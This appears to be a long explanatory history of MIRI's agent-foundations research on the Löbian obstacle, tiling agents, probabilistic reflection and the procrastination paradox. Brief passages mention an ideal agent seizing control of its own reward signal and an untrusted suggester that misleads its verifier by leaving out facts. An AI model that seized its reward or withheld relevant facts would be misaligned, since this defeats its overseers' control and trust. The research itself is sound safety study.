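Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable P exists. The theorem applies to a space that is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and convex, meaning that any mixture of two points in the space is also in it. If a rule assigns to each point a non-empty convex set of points in the space, and the rule respects limits, then some point lies in the set assigned to it. The rule *f* meets these conditions. But the theorem gives no method for finding the point, so the proof doesn't show how to compute P.

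### Whether Löb's theorem holds for probabilities

In the example of the two registers, a parent that reasoned in a consistent theory could not rule out that this theory proves 1 + 1 = 8. But a P that satisfies the reflection principle and assigns probability 1 to arithmetic gives "1 + 1 = 8" probability 0, so it assigns probability 1 to the statement that P('1 + 1 = 8') is below 1%. It therefore also assigns probability 1 to "if P('1 + 1 = 8') is at least 99%, then 1 + 1 = 8", because the condition is false with probability 1. A direct counterpart of Löb's theorem would then require P to assign probability 1 to "1 + 1 = 8", so no such counterpart holds for P.

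Armstrong took up the general question in *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, a LessWrong post of 26 April 2013, two days after the workshop ended. The proof of Löb's theorem repeatedly combines "A → B is provable" with "A is provable" to get "B is provable", and this step fails to carry over to probabilities. An agent that gives 90% to A → B and 90% to A may give B only 80%, so B can fall below a threshold for belief that both premises meet.

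The two kinds of system also differ on Henkin's question, which asks whether a sentence that states its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem shows that it is. The probabilistic version of such a sentence would be "you assign this sentence more than 30%", and the reflection principle allows it to have probability 1 or 0. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, from August 2014, began as an attempt to analyse these probabilistic sentences by proving a probabilistic form of Löb's theorem.

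None of this let the parent approve its successor, because the parent's argument has to cover every pair of numbers at once and the reflection principle supplies certainty about only one sentence at a time. If P gave probability 1 to the general form of the principle, a contradiction would follow. Christiano told a LessWrong commenter that P gives the general statement probability 0, although the statement is true and P gives each instance probability 1. The authors did not know whether P could assert a weaker but still useful principle about itself.

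### How mathematicians and LessWrong readers responded

MIRI released a draft on 22 March 2013. According to MIRI (2013), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and several other professional mathematicians commented on it within hours. John Baez, a mathematical physicist at UC Riverside, discussed it on Google+ and then in a longer blog article, and he attended a MIRI workshop that December. Some LessWrong readers gave this attention as much weight as the theorem. One had never expected the institute to produce anything of scientific note. Another became more confident that it could attract good mathematicians, but still thought it unlikely to succeed in its mission.

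The readers also found mistakes. As first printed, the main theorem covered only sentences that do not mention P, which made it trivial, because a P that takes only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. One of the authors replied that the proof covered the larger language and that the printed statement was missing a symbol. Baez had thought that one of the paper's three axioms for coherence, that contradictions have probability 0, was unnecessary. Readers of the *Walkthrough* later worked out that the axioms as written did not seem to guarantee equal probabilities for equivalent sentences such as "A and B" and "B and A". Adding an axiom that guaranteed this made the axiom about contradictions redundant.

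Several people disliked the one-way arrow in the principle. The authors had tried closed intervals without success. One author was content with the small error and compared it to programming, where programmers never rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

A commenter showed that the error also makes P certain of a false statement about itself, the sentence G that is equivalent to "P('G') < 1". Under the weaker principle, P(G) must be 1, because any lower value would make P certain of G. G is therefore false, though P is wrong only by an infinitesimal amount. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* later proved that every P of this kind puts all its weight on non-standard models, which contain infinitely large numbers in addition to the ordinary ones. It gives no weight to the ordinary whole numbers, which the axioms of arithmetic are meant to describe.

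The most troubling comment for anyone who wanted to build agents concerned a simple choice. Option B pays 5. Option A pays 10 unless a certain sentence G is true, and P assigns G a probability of 10%, so A is worth 9 on average. But suppose P also assigns probability 1 to the agent taking B. The agent's beliefs about what would follow *if it took A* are then almost unconstrained, and may give G a probability above 50%. This makes A look worse than B, so the agent takes B, which confirms the prediction. Another participant had met similar problems when trying to combine the principle with updateless decision theory, and tentatively concluded that the principle was too weak for this use.

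### What was still missing

In his announcement, Yudkowsky called the result a possible triumph over Tarski's theorem but said it did not remove the Löbian obstacle. Removing it would take a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

Yudkowsky was more cautious still about a second application, to set theory, and warned that it could easily fail. In naive set theory every property defines a set, which leads to Russell's paradox. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not. The group hoped to keep a set for every property by assigning probabilities to membership, so that Russell's set would belong to itself with probability one half.

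Participants in a July 2013 workshop found a different problem with how a system could learn mathematical facts from examples. Some statements make a claim about every number, and the claim can be checked one number at a time, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". Others have the form "for every number there is another such that ...", as in "for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2", and no single case can refute them. The participants proved that a system that becomes certain of every true statement of the first kind, through something like scientific induction, can end up giving probability zero to true statements of the second kind.

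Later work filled some of the gaps in Christiano's construction. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) applied a similar idea to programs that reason about one another, using an idealised device that may answer questions about a program's output at random. *Logical Induction* (2016) introduced a computable method that handles a sentence like "you will assign me less than 80%" by assigning it a probability that gets ever closer to 80%. Meanwhile, MIRI's researchers had found that probabilistic reflection allows an agent to put off a task forever.

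Yudkowsky had come to the April workshop with a draft about the Löbian obstacle, and he revised it heavily based on what the participants found. He published it in June 2013 as *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Nobody had yet built a tiling agent on probabilistic reflection, and most of the paper dealt with agents that act on proofs.

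## The tiling agents paper of 2013

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* for readers who knew a lot of mathematics. It ran to about 20,000 words. MIRI released the draft on 6 June, and its *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) presented the paper as an explanation of one of the key open problems on MIRI's agenda. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff revised the paper in October.

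The agents in the paper have a goal and take an action only after proving that it will either achieve the goal or change nothing important, much like the successor in the register example. The paper examines what else such an agent needs before it can sensibly build another agent.

### Four aims

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had four aims for the way an agent trusts proofs:

- *Trust that never runs down.* An agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end, and the mathematics they use never falls below some fixed strength.
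- *Coherent general beliefs.* If an agent proves that it can prove a statement about each number separately, it can also prove the statement about all numbers at once.
- *Trust in its own code.* If an agent proves that its own prover would prove a statement, it can act on the statement without running the prover.
- *Equal trust in outside provers.* If an agent knows that another machine proves theorems by the same rules, it trusts that machine's results as much as its own.

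An agent that fails these aims can waste a lot of effort. Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, gave an example in MIRI's interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014). An agent wants to build a spaceship but must first be sure that the ship won't blow up. Proving this is tedious, so the agent writes a program to fill in the details and check them, and the program reports success. The agent has already proved that the program works correctly, so it now knows that a proof exists. But it cannot conclude from this that the ship is safe. It has to go through the proof line by line, even though it already knows that every line will be correct.

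*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver's response to the tiling paper, points out that a short argument can show that a proof exists even when the proof is astronomically long.

### Three principles

The paper also lays down three principles for how an agent should reason about its successors.

The Vingean principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found he could not predict what characters much smarter than himself would do. Under this principle, a parent may prove, for example, that a successor's motors switch on only after its checker has accepted a proof, but may not rely on knowing which action the successor will take.

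The tiling principle requires an agent to be able to approve agents similar to itself. The naturalistic principle requires it to treat itself as part of the world, with no boundary between the matter it thinks with and the matter it acts on.

The Löbian obstacle appears only when an agent must satisfy all three principles at once. Without the Vingean principle, the parent could work out which numbers the successor will write, 2 and 6, and check them itself, so it would not need to know that the successor's theory is sound. Without the tiling principle, the parent could build a successor with a weaker theory, as in the hierarchy of successively weaker theories that runs out.

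Without the naturalistic principle, the agent could follow one rule for the outside world and another for its own code. It would have to prove that an action on the world achieves the goal before taking it, but to change its code it would only have to prove that the new version will follow the same two rules. The agent could prove this by reading the new code, without having to infer that something is true because the new version has proved it.

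Such schemes draw the arbitrary line between agent and world that Yudkowsky had objected to in 2012, and they are not very safe. If the rule for internal changes forbids some modification, the agent might build an outside machine to make that modification. Even plugging in a new processor is awkward, because part of the world then becomes part of the mind.

A natural idea is to merge the two rules into one that covers every action. Call an action acceptable if it is safe, or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable. One might hope that the chain of proofs must eventually end in a proof that the action is safe. It doesn't, for the following reason:

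1. Take any action, and let A be the sentence "this action is acceptable".
2. By definition, if A is provable, then A is true. The agent's theory can prove this, because it follows directly from the definition.
3. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves A.

The agent would accept every action, including writing 1 and 1 in the registers.

In another failed attempt, the agent accepts an action if its theory proves that the action is safe, or proves that it proves this, and so on to any depth. When a successor accepts an action, the parent can show that the theory proves "there is some depth at which this action is provably safe". But to conclude from this that such a depth exists, the parent would again have to trust its own theory.

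### Infinitely descending theories

In the hierarchy of theories, each theory proves the soundness of the one below it, which causes a problem at the lowest theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore tried a series with no lowest theory. D₀ is Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for D₁, D₁ is Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for D₂, and so on. An agent that reasons in D₀ can then approve a successor that reasons in D₁, which can approve one that reasons in D₂.

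The definition, which MIRI's researchers nicknamed the waterfall, looks circular because each theory depends on one that comes later. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* (Stiennon 2013) presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition.

Unfortunately, all the theories in this plain version are inconsistent. Let X be the statement "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent".

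1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves X. Each theory in the sequence includes Peano arithmetic, so each one proves that the next theory is inconsistent.
2. But each theory also has axioms from which it follows that the next theory is consistent. So each theory contradicts itself, and X is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can follow this argument. It therefore proves "if Peano arithmetic proves X, then X".
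4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves X. Since its theorems are true, every theory in the sequence really is inconsistent.

The repair is to attach a condition to the new axioms. It uses ZF, which is ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. As with Gödel's coding, every proof in ZF corresponds to a number. For each sentence φ, the theory Dₙ now has this axiom:

*If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then if Dₙ₊₁ proves φ, φ is true.*

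For any particular *n*, one can check the condition with a simple calculation, by decoding the number and examining the result line by line. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, *n* never encodes such a proof. Peano arithmetic can carry out each of these calculations, so every Dₙ proves its own condition and therefore the full soundness schema for the next theory.

The argument against the plain version now fails at its second step. To conclude that *every* theory contradicts itself, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that the condition holds for every *n*. This amounts to proving that ZF is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do.

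Blocking one route to a contradiction does not rule out others, so the paper also proves that the repaired theories are consistent. In outline:

1. Suppose that D₀ proves a contradiction. Some line of that proof is the first false one. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, and the rules of logic never lead from truths to a falsehood, so the false line must be one of the new axioms.
2. An "if ... then" sentence is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false. So 0 does not encode a contradiction in ZF, and D₁ proves some false sentence.
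3. The proof of that sentence in D₁ must also contain a false axiom. So 1 does not encode a contradiction in ZF either, and D₂ proves some false sentence. The same goes for every later number.
4. Therefore, if D₀ is inconsistent, no number encodes a contradiction in ZF, which means that ZF is consistent.

This reasoning requires only Peano arithmetic plus a notion of truth for arithmetical sentences, so ZF can reproduce it. If D₀ were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction in D₀ and deduce its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, D₀ is too.

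### The price of the condition

Adding the statement "ZF is consistent" to each theory in the repaired sequence would make the condition hold for every *n*. The argument against the plain version would then work again, and the enlarged theories would be inconsistent. Each Dₙ therefore proves, without the addition, that ZF is inconsistent.

An agent that reasons in D₀ thus believes that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, but for any specific number, the agent can prove that it does not encode one. These beliefs do not formally contradict each other, but the first is false.

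The false belief does no harm in the register example. If a successor's theory is consistent and includes Peano arithmetic, it cannot prove that 1 + 1 = 8, because it proves by calculation that 1 + 1 ≠ 8. The false belief matters for statements that no single calculation can refute, such as the claim that a search will eventually end. For example, the agent could approve a successor that sets the registers only after finding a contradiction in ZF, because D₀ proves that the search for one will succeed. In fact, the search would never end.

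Participants at the December 2013 workshop looked for something better. In *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, Fallenstein (2013) described a sequence of sound theories that she and Christiano had built. Each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, but a parent needs more than this if its successor's proofs go beyond what calculation can check.

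The gap between the two results reflects a general limit, which Łełyk and Walsh (2025) state in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* in terms of 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong theories in which every theory is 2-consistent and proves that the next one is 2-consistent. A theory that proves the full soundness schema of the next one also proves that it is 2-consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore could not have obtained a sequence in which every theory was sound by choosing a different condition.

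### Comparing the two constructions

The paper's other construction is Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, in which parent and successor share one theory with an unspecified number κ. The theory's theorems are true whatever number κ stands for, so the agent need not believe anything false about ZF. But most of the trust this construction provides depends on κ being greater than 0, which the theory cannot prove.

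| Aim | Infinitely descending theories | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Trust that never runs down | Yes | Yes |
| Coherent general beliefs | Only when the next theory proves each case | Only if κ > 0 |
| Trust in its own code | No, since each theory trusts later ones but not itself | Only if κ > 0, and for one step fewer |
| Equal trust in outside provers | Not if the prover uses the agent's own theory | Only if κ > 0, and for one step fewer |

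Neither construction fully achieves coherent general beliefs, and Weaver showed that none could. The argument applies to any consistent theory S that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For each number *g*, S proves the statement "*g* does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S". If *g* encodes no such proof, S proves the statement by calculation. If *g* does encode one, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including this statement. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves that it can prove the statement for every *g*. If S had coherent general beliefs, it would then prove that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and thus prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

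The two constructions showed only that agents can keep approving one another without their mathematics falling below a fixed strength. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer either as a description of a reasonable mind. A rational agent should not be convinced that ZF is inconsistent. With parametric polymorphism, it is unclear what κ would mean to the agent, or what it would mean for the agent to really believe such a theory.

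### Successors with sensors

So far, the successor knows nothing about the world that its parent doesn't know. A real successor would make observations after its parent had built it. In the register example, suppose the required sum and product appear on two dials that only the successor can read.

One remedy is to have the successor prove a conditional statement, such as "if the dials show 8 and 12, writing 2 and 6 achieves the goal". The parent can then check that the successor's rule is safe for each possible combination of readings. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and 20 on-off sensors already have more than a million.

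The parent should instead be able to reason that the sensors report accurately, that the successor believes only what they report, and that whatever the successor concludes from accurate reports is true. Human programmers think about programs this way. They have an idea of some object in the room, know which data in the program represents it, and can judge whether the two match.

The soundness schema does not cover this case, because it states only that the theorems of a fixed theory are true, and the successor adds new facts to its theory as it makes observations. The parent has to know that *anything* the successor deduces from true additions will be true. To express this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff represented the environment by a set, which they called the territory, and used set theory to define what it means for a sentence to be true in that territory. The parent can then prove that the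 successor's beliefs match the territory, whatever the sensors show.

This brought back the problem the paper had just avoided. The parent needs all of ZF to reason about truth in the territory. The parent's own parent has to trust that reasoning, so it must also assume that ZF has a model, which ZF cannot prove. The agent before that needs a still stronger theory. The series therefore again descends one level with each successor and eventually runs out. The paper says that parametric polymorphism could probably be applied to ZF to stop the descent, but gives no proof. It also expresses the hope that someone will find a simpler method that needs less set theory.

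### From proof to expected utility

The paper, like Fallenstein and Soares's later one, divides each agent into an untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier that checks the suggester's proofs. The suggester can be arbitrarily clever and opaque, because the worst it can do is withhold a good proof, in which case the agent does nothing.

The division works because logic is monotonic, meaning that a new fact never invalidates an earlier proof. Probabilistic reasoning lacks this property. Suppose an agent accepts any bet with an expected value of at least $20. A bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails, so its expected value is $30 and the agent accepts. If the coin has already landed tails, the bet is worth only $10. A suggester that knows this and does not mention it can still get the agent to accept the bet, though every calculation it submits is correct. With higher stakes,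 a malicious suggester could cause a catastrophe by leaving out relevant facts.

The paper avoids this problem by requiring a successor to observe the value of every uncertain quantity before it acts. The parent can then trust the successor, because the suggester has nothing left to conceal. But this requirement removes most of the reason for using probabilities. The agent cannot even assign an event a probability of 0.7 and raise it to 1 after seeing the event happen, because its theory would then contain both values and imply that 0.7 = 1. The paper's abstract describes the extension as very crude.

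The last part of the paper is about what an agent with limited computing power should try to achieve. Except in trivial cases, such an agent cannot find the best possible action, because there are too many actions to consider. The paper discusses two alternatives.

An agent could settle for any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. Suppose the level is 2 × 10¹⁵ and the agent finds an action that guarantees 10¹⁶. It might then choose a lottery with a 30% chance of taking that action, a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of destroying 10¹⁶ units of value. Nobody would want this plan, but it meets the agent's standard because its expected utility is 0.3 × 10¹⁶ − 0.1 × 10¹⁶, which is exactly 2 × 10¹⁵.

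Or an agent could start with a default plan and switch whenever it finds a better one, which the authors considered a more promising approach. But the agent may switch too soon. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth and the agent's default is to do nothing, the first alternative it finds might be to immediately save a thousand people and then shut down. This beats doing nothing, so the agent does it and never finds the plan that would have saved billions. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also works by switching, and is supposed to avoid such mistakes by considering the value of searching further, but Yudkowsky considered its criterion for switching underspecified.

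Both problems remained open. The paper had no general criterion that an agent reasoning with probabilities could use to decide whether to modify itself, and only the two flawed proposals for agents with limited computing power.

### What the authors thought the paper was for

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the LessWrong post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky wrote that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work. He and Herreshoff had chosen first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics, because it came with well-developed tools for self-reference. It represents most of the real world poorly, but it suits the inside of a computer chip much better because engineers design chips to behave predictably. Yudkowsky expected self-modification to take place inside chips at first.

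He compared the work to the theory of chess. A description of how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who cannot give even that description is confused about the game and has no hope of building a player with limited computing power. He conceded that he could not be certain the same was true of self-modifying AI.

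In the discussion below the post, he acknowledged that the Löbian obstacle might be a shallow problem that people able to build a safe AI would solve along the way. He valued it because one could tell whether a proposed solution worked. Working through it also made it possible to state the later problems in the paper. Before anyone had a formal model of a suggester and a verifier, nobody could say precisely why that design fails for probabilities.

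Yudkowsky cited AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, as a precedent. AIXI had been useful partly because it let critics say exactly what they disliked about it, for instance that such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal. He said the paper would be worth writing if it led to a list of five important properties that the tiling design lacked. Some readers doubted that work on this particular model would ever be relevant to real systems, and the dispute continued for years.

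The paper also acknowledged that theorem provers of the time needed human guidance to verify large systems. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the language model Claude has since proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

### Weaver's response

Weaver had been working on truth and circularity for about five years when he read the paper, and he immediately thought his ideas should apply. He attended the first day of MIRI's December workshop. According to MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), he gave a tutorial there on his response.

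The obvious way to help the spaceship builder is to change the rule for acting, so that the agent may build the ship if it proves either "the ship is safe" or "it is provable that the ship is safe." This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because the agent can act on the existence of a proof without concluding that the ship is safe.

Weaver showed that this rule is too narrow. Suppose the agent can prove that the ship is safe if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and that a proof of the ship's safety exists if the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was unresolved when he gave the example. The agent should be allowed to build in either case, but it does not know which case holds, so it has proved neither of the statements that would permit it to build.

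The agent also cannot delete every "it is provable that" from what it has proved. Peano arithmetic proves that if it can prove its own consistency, then it can prove 0 = 1. Deleting the references to provability turns this into "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's solution adds the notion of a *warranted* statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. W(A) means "A is warranted". The main rules are that A implies W(A), and that if every instance of a general statement is warranted, the general statement is too. He left out the converse of the first rule, that W(A) implies A, because it would amount to asserting that all justifications are sound, including those that rely on the rule itself. He also did not assume that every statement about warrant is either true or false, since justifications might refer to each other in a circle.

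These precautions keep self-referential sentences from causing contradictions in the system. For example, a sentence L can be equivalent to "L is not warranted". The system proves that L is false without contradicting itself, but it would contradict itself if W(L) implied L.

Weaver then proved that such a system can vouch for itself in a limited way:

1. One of its axioms states that all the other axioms are warranted. That axiom is warranted too, because A implies W(A).
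2. If the premises of a step in a proof are warranted, so is the conclusion.
3. Going through any proof line by line, one finds that its last line is warranted.

The system can carry out this argument, so it proves the single statement that all its theorems are warranted. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, since being warranted does not imply being true. Weaver also proved that if the system's starting arithmetic is sound, the system never proves that a false arithmetical statement is warranted.

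Agents in Weaver's scheme follow an extra rule that whenever A permits an action, W(A) permits it too. The spaceship builder knows that a proof of safety exists, deduces that the ship's safety is warranted, and builds the ship. In the Riemann hypothesis example, safety is warranted in both cases, so the agent can go ahead without knowing which one holds. If the agent has proved that it can prove every instance of a general statement, the general statement is warranted. The agent can then act on the statement without being able to prove it, which avoids the problem that coherent general beliefs are impossible.

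The rule lets an agent trust its own prover and an assistant that proves theorems. It does not by itself let the agent build a successor that acts, because the agent would have to trust every judgement the successor might make. Weaver avoided this problem by letting the second agent think but not act, so that it could only report theorems to the first. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change, a restriction that gives up much of the self-modification the paper was meant to explain. A participant in the 2011 LessWrong discussion had also wanted to keep part of the agent fixed.

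If the successor is allowed to act, Weaver's system can still support a chain of successors, but each needs a stricter standard for acting than its parent. An agent willing to act on the ninefold statement "it is warranted that it is warranted that ... the goal will be achieved" can build a successor that requires eight layers. If the successor proves the eightfold statement, that statement is provable and therefore warranted, which gives the parent its ninth layer. The next successor needs seven layers, and so on until none are left. To make the chain endless, Weaver replaced nine by an unspecified number κ, much as Fallenstein had. All the agents then reason in the same theory, though the standard for acting still becomes slightly stricter with each successor.

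Weaver called Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions clever but said they had a nonstandard flavour, and admitted that his own chain did too. He thought this was probably unavoidable unless someone changed the problem. By the time MIRI interviewed him in February 2014, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong had proved a theorem that made this suspicion precise. An agent that freely hands its goal to a copy of itself has to allow for the possibility that the copy will do the same, and so on for ever. Weaver preferred parametric polymorphism to the other available approaches, but he felt that the description of the problem was missing something essential.

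## The Vingean reflection agenda of 2014 and 2015

By early 2014 MIRI had several partial designs for tiling agents, but its researchers did not consider any of them a description of a rational mind. That year the tiling problem became one item in a written research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). The agenda set out three challenges in building a system smarter than people. The system should reliably pursue the goals its designers give it, those goals should be good, and the system should cooperate when its programmers correct their own mistakes.

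Most of the agenda concerns the reliable pursuit of goals, which Soares and Fallenstein divided into four topics:

- *Realistic world-models:* how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent itself.
- *Decision theory:* what makes an action the best one available.
- *Logical uncertainty:* how to reason well about mathematical facts that one has not had time to work out.
- *Vingean reflection:* how to reason about agents smarter than oneself.

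The agenda covered problems that few other people were studying and on which researchers could make immediate progress. It left out program verification, the use of proofs to show that software does what it should, because an active community was already working on it.

Soares and Fallenstein included Vingean reflection in the agenda because a superintelligent system might arise through self-improvement rather than direct design. They compared a military drone with an artificial general. Existing methods could verify that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war will devise strategies that nobody listed in advance.

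They conceded that an agent with perfect judgement under logical uncertainty would also judge its successors well. But designers make mistakes, and a mistake here could do great harm, so they thought it prudent to study an agent's judgement of its successors separately.

### What proofs could teach about other agents

On 15 January 2015 MIRI released *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, the fourth of six reports that explained the agenda. In it, Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work on tiling agents and defended the decision to study agents that act on proofs.

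Fallenstein and Soares began with the standard theory of rational choice, in which an agent maximises expected utility. The usual way to find the best plan is backward induction, which works out the best action for every situation that could arise at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the present. An agent that did this would know from the start what it would do in every future situation, so its later versions could not be any smarter. Fallenstein and Soares objected to the model because it leaves out what they wanted to study, which is how an agent can rely on decisions it cannot yet make, and not because the calculation is impractical.

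Human programmers routinely know what a program is meant to achieve without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The team behind Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they could have played world-class chess themselves, but they knew from the code that it was searching for winning moves. Fallenstein and Soares wanted a formal model of this kind of knowledge. Existing models of logical uncertainty did not provide one, but it is possible to prove a general fact about a program without running it.

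Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their results might not carry over to AI systems that reason in other ways, but they had some reason to hope they would. Engineers already use formal logic when they need very high confidence in software such as an autopilot. An AI that is about to make a dangerous change to its own code may need something similar, even if it otherwise reasons with probabilities. They also expected the proof-based models to help show what kind of reasoning under logical uncertainty a self-improving agent would need.

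Their best evidence was the procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky had described in 2013. It had already appeared both in agents that use proofs and in one that uses probabilities.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. Each day it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it is in the same situation the next day, with the same code. It presses the button unless it can prove that a later version will.

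Suppose that the agent also accepts that whatever its later versions prove is true. On Monday it can reason as follows:

1. If Monday's version waits, Tuesday's version will either press the button or wait.
2. Tuesday's version will wait only if it has proved that a later version will press the button.
3. Whatever Tuesday's version proves is true.
4. So someone will press the button in either case, and Monday's version can safely wait.

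On Tuesday the agent faces the same choice, finds the same proof, and waits again. Every later version does the same, so none ever presses the button, although each has proved that a later one will.

Löb's theorem already implies that something must go wrong here, because a theory that contains its own soundness schema proves everything. But as Fallenstein and Soares pointed out in their 2014 paper, the argument about the button needs only an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough. It does not depend on self-referential sentences or the details of formal proof, so they expected agents that do not reason by proof to be at risk of the same mistake.

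An agent that reasons in ZFC does not make this mistake. It cannot prove the third line, so it finds no reason to wait and presses the button on Monday. Fallenstein and Soares described the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. Anyone who removes the obstacle must keep the paradox from returning.

In a comment on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a reader questioned whether there was any problem to solve. The reader observed that the argument shows each day's version may rely on the next, but the chain has no last version to press the button. If some quantity had to fall with each successor and could not fall forever, some version would press it. This diagnosis is correct, but such a limit also brought the hierarchy of theories to an end.

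### How the earlier constructions handle the button

The hierarchy has a built-in step limit. If Monday's version of the agent reasons in T₇, it can wait and trust Tuesday's version, which reasons in T₆, to press the button. If each version waits in this way, the agent is down to T₀ by the following Monday. It then has no weaker theory left to trust, so it presses the button. The agent finishes its task a week late and can no longer approve new versions of itself.

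Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's infinitely descending sequence of theories has no last member. Monday's version of the agent reasons in D₀ and trusts D₁, Tuesday's version reasons in D₁ and trusts D₂, and so on, and every version leaves the button for a later one to press. Each theory proves the false statement that some version will press it. The theories are still consistent because no single day can refute that statement. If nobody presses the button on Wednesday, someone could still press it later. The same is true of their other false theorem, that ZF is inconsistent, which no single day can refute either.

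Fallenstein showed in a 2014 working paper that Christiano's probabilistic reflection also allows procrastination, in almost the same form. This fits the discovery that such a P gives no weight to the ordinary whole numbers. In the non-standard models that P does give weight to, the sentence "someone presses the button on day *n*, for some *n*" can be true because *n* is infinitely large, and no agent ever reaches that day.

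Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism avoids the paradox. Its axioms about trust hold trivially when the unspecified number K is 0, and everything the theory proves must hold in that case too. So if the theory proves a statement that does not mention K, Peano arithmetic alone also proves it. The agent can therefore wait only if it can prove, without trusting its successor's proofs, that someone will press the button. It has no such proof, so it presses the button on Monday.

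This protection limits the agent's trust to certain goals. The agent can approve a successor that is "safe for K steps", because when K is 0 there are no steps left in which anything could go wrong. But if its goal is to have someone press the button within K days, then when K is 0 the deadline is today, and only the agent can meet it. An agent with this protection can therefore rely on its successor to avoid harm but cannot leave an unfinished task to it, even if the successor would do the job better. It can delegate the task only if it can prove, without relying on the successor's own proofs, that the successor will complete it. It will seldom have such a proof about a much smarter successor.

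People outside MIRI's staff also worked on these constructions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* index lists a post from 9 May 2014 in which a user called Squark proposed parametric polymorphism with transfinite numbers, which continue the count beyond all the whole numbers. A countdown that starts at the first infinite number must still end, but its length is not fixed until the first step down. The index also lists an early draft from April 2015 about tiling agents with paraconsistent logic, which Yudkowsky and Goertzel had discussed in 2004.

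### Trusting a successor never to do harm

Fallenstein and Christiano offer a different compromise, a sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. Consistency is much weaker than soundness, but it is enough to trust the next theory's proofs of claims that a single calculation could refute.

Suppose a computer could in principle calculate what happens up to any given time, and consider the claim that at every time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world. If this claim were false, the AI would have destroyed the world by some particular time, and the next theory in the sequence could prove this by calculation. If that theory also proved the claim, it would contradict itself. The parent knows that the next theory is consistent, so if that theory proves the claim, the parent can conclude that the claim is true.

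The same argument does not work for "someone will press the button", because no single calculation can refute that statement, so this kind of agent cannot justify waiting forever. But unlike the agent that starts with T₇, it can approve an endless series of successors.

Fallenstein and Soares found a way to use this for expected utility, even though comparing two plans seems to involve the whole infinite future. They assumed that later rewards count for less, so that the total is finite. For example, if each day's reward is between 0 and 1 and each day counts half as much as the day before, everything after the first ten days can add at most 1/512 to the total. If a plan is worse than the default, a calculation covering enough days would show that even perfect rewards afterwards could not make up the difference. "This plan is at least as good as the default" is therefore also a claim that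 a single calculation could refute, so the parent can trust its successor's proofs of it.

### Agents as part of their environment

Fallenstein and Soares presented their paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Quebec City in August 2014. They built on a proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring called space-time embedded intelligence. In most formal models, including Hutter's AIXI, the agent stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. Orseau and Ring made the agent's program part of the environment, so the environment can change the program.

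AIXI assumes that its future versions will go on maximising utility, but an embedded agent has to establish this, because its future versions are objects in the world like any other. It therefore needs the same justification for keeping its code unchanged as for rewriting it.

To study this choice, Fallenstein and Soares considered an agent that makes one observation and takes one action. The action determines both what the agent does to the world and which program will run next. The agent wants to approve a successor that, like itself, checks proofs supplied by an untrusted component and otherwise falls back on a default plan. They proved that it can do so if it can establish three things:

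- It knows how the action's expected utility depends on what the successor does. This includes the chance that the successor never gets to act as a program at all, for instance because something interferes with the computer.
- The successor's default plan is at least as good as its own.
- Whatever the successor's theory proves about the value of its actions is true.

The first two conditions concern the world, and an agent might well be able to check them. The third is the familiar soundness condition, so the Löbian obstacle remains, but the result shows that it is the only difficulty in this model that comes from logic.

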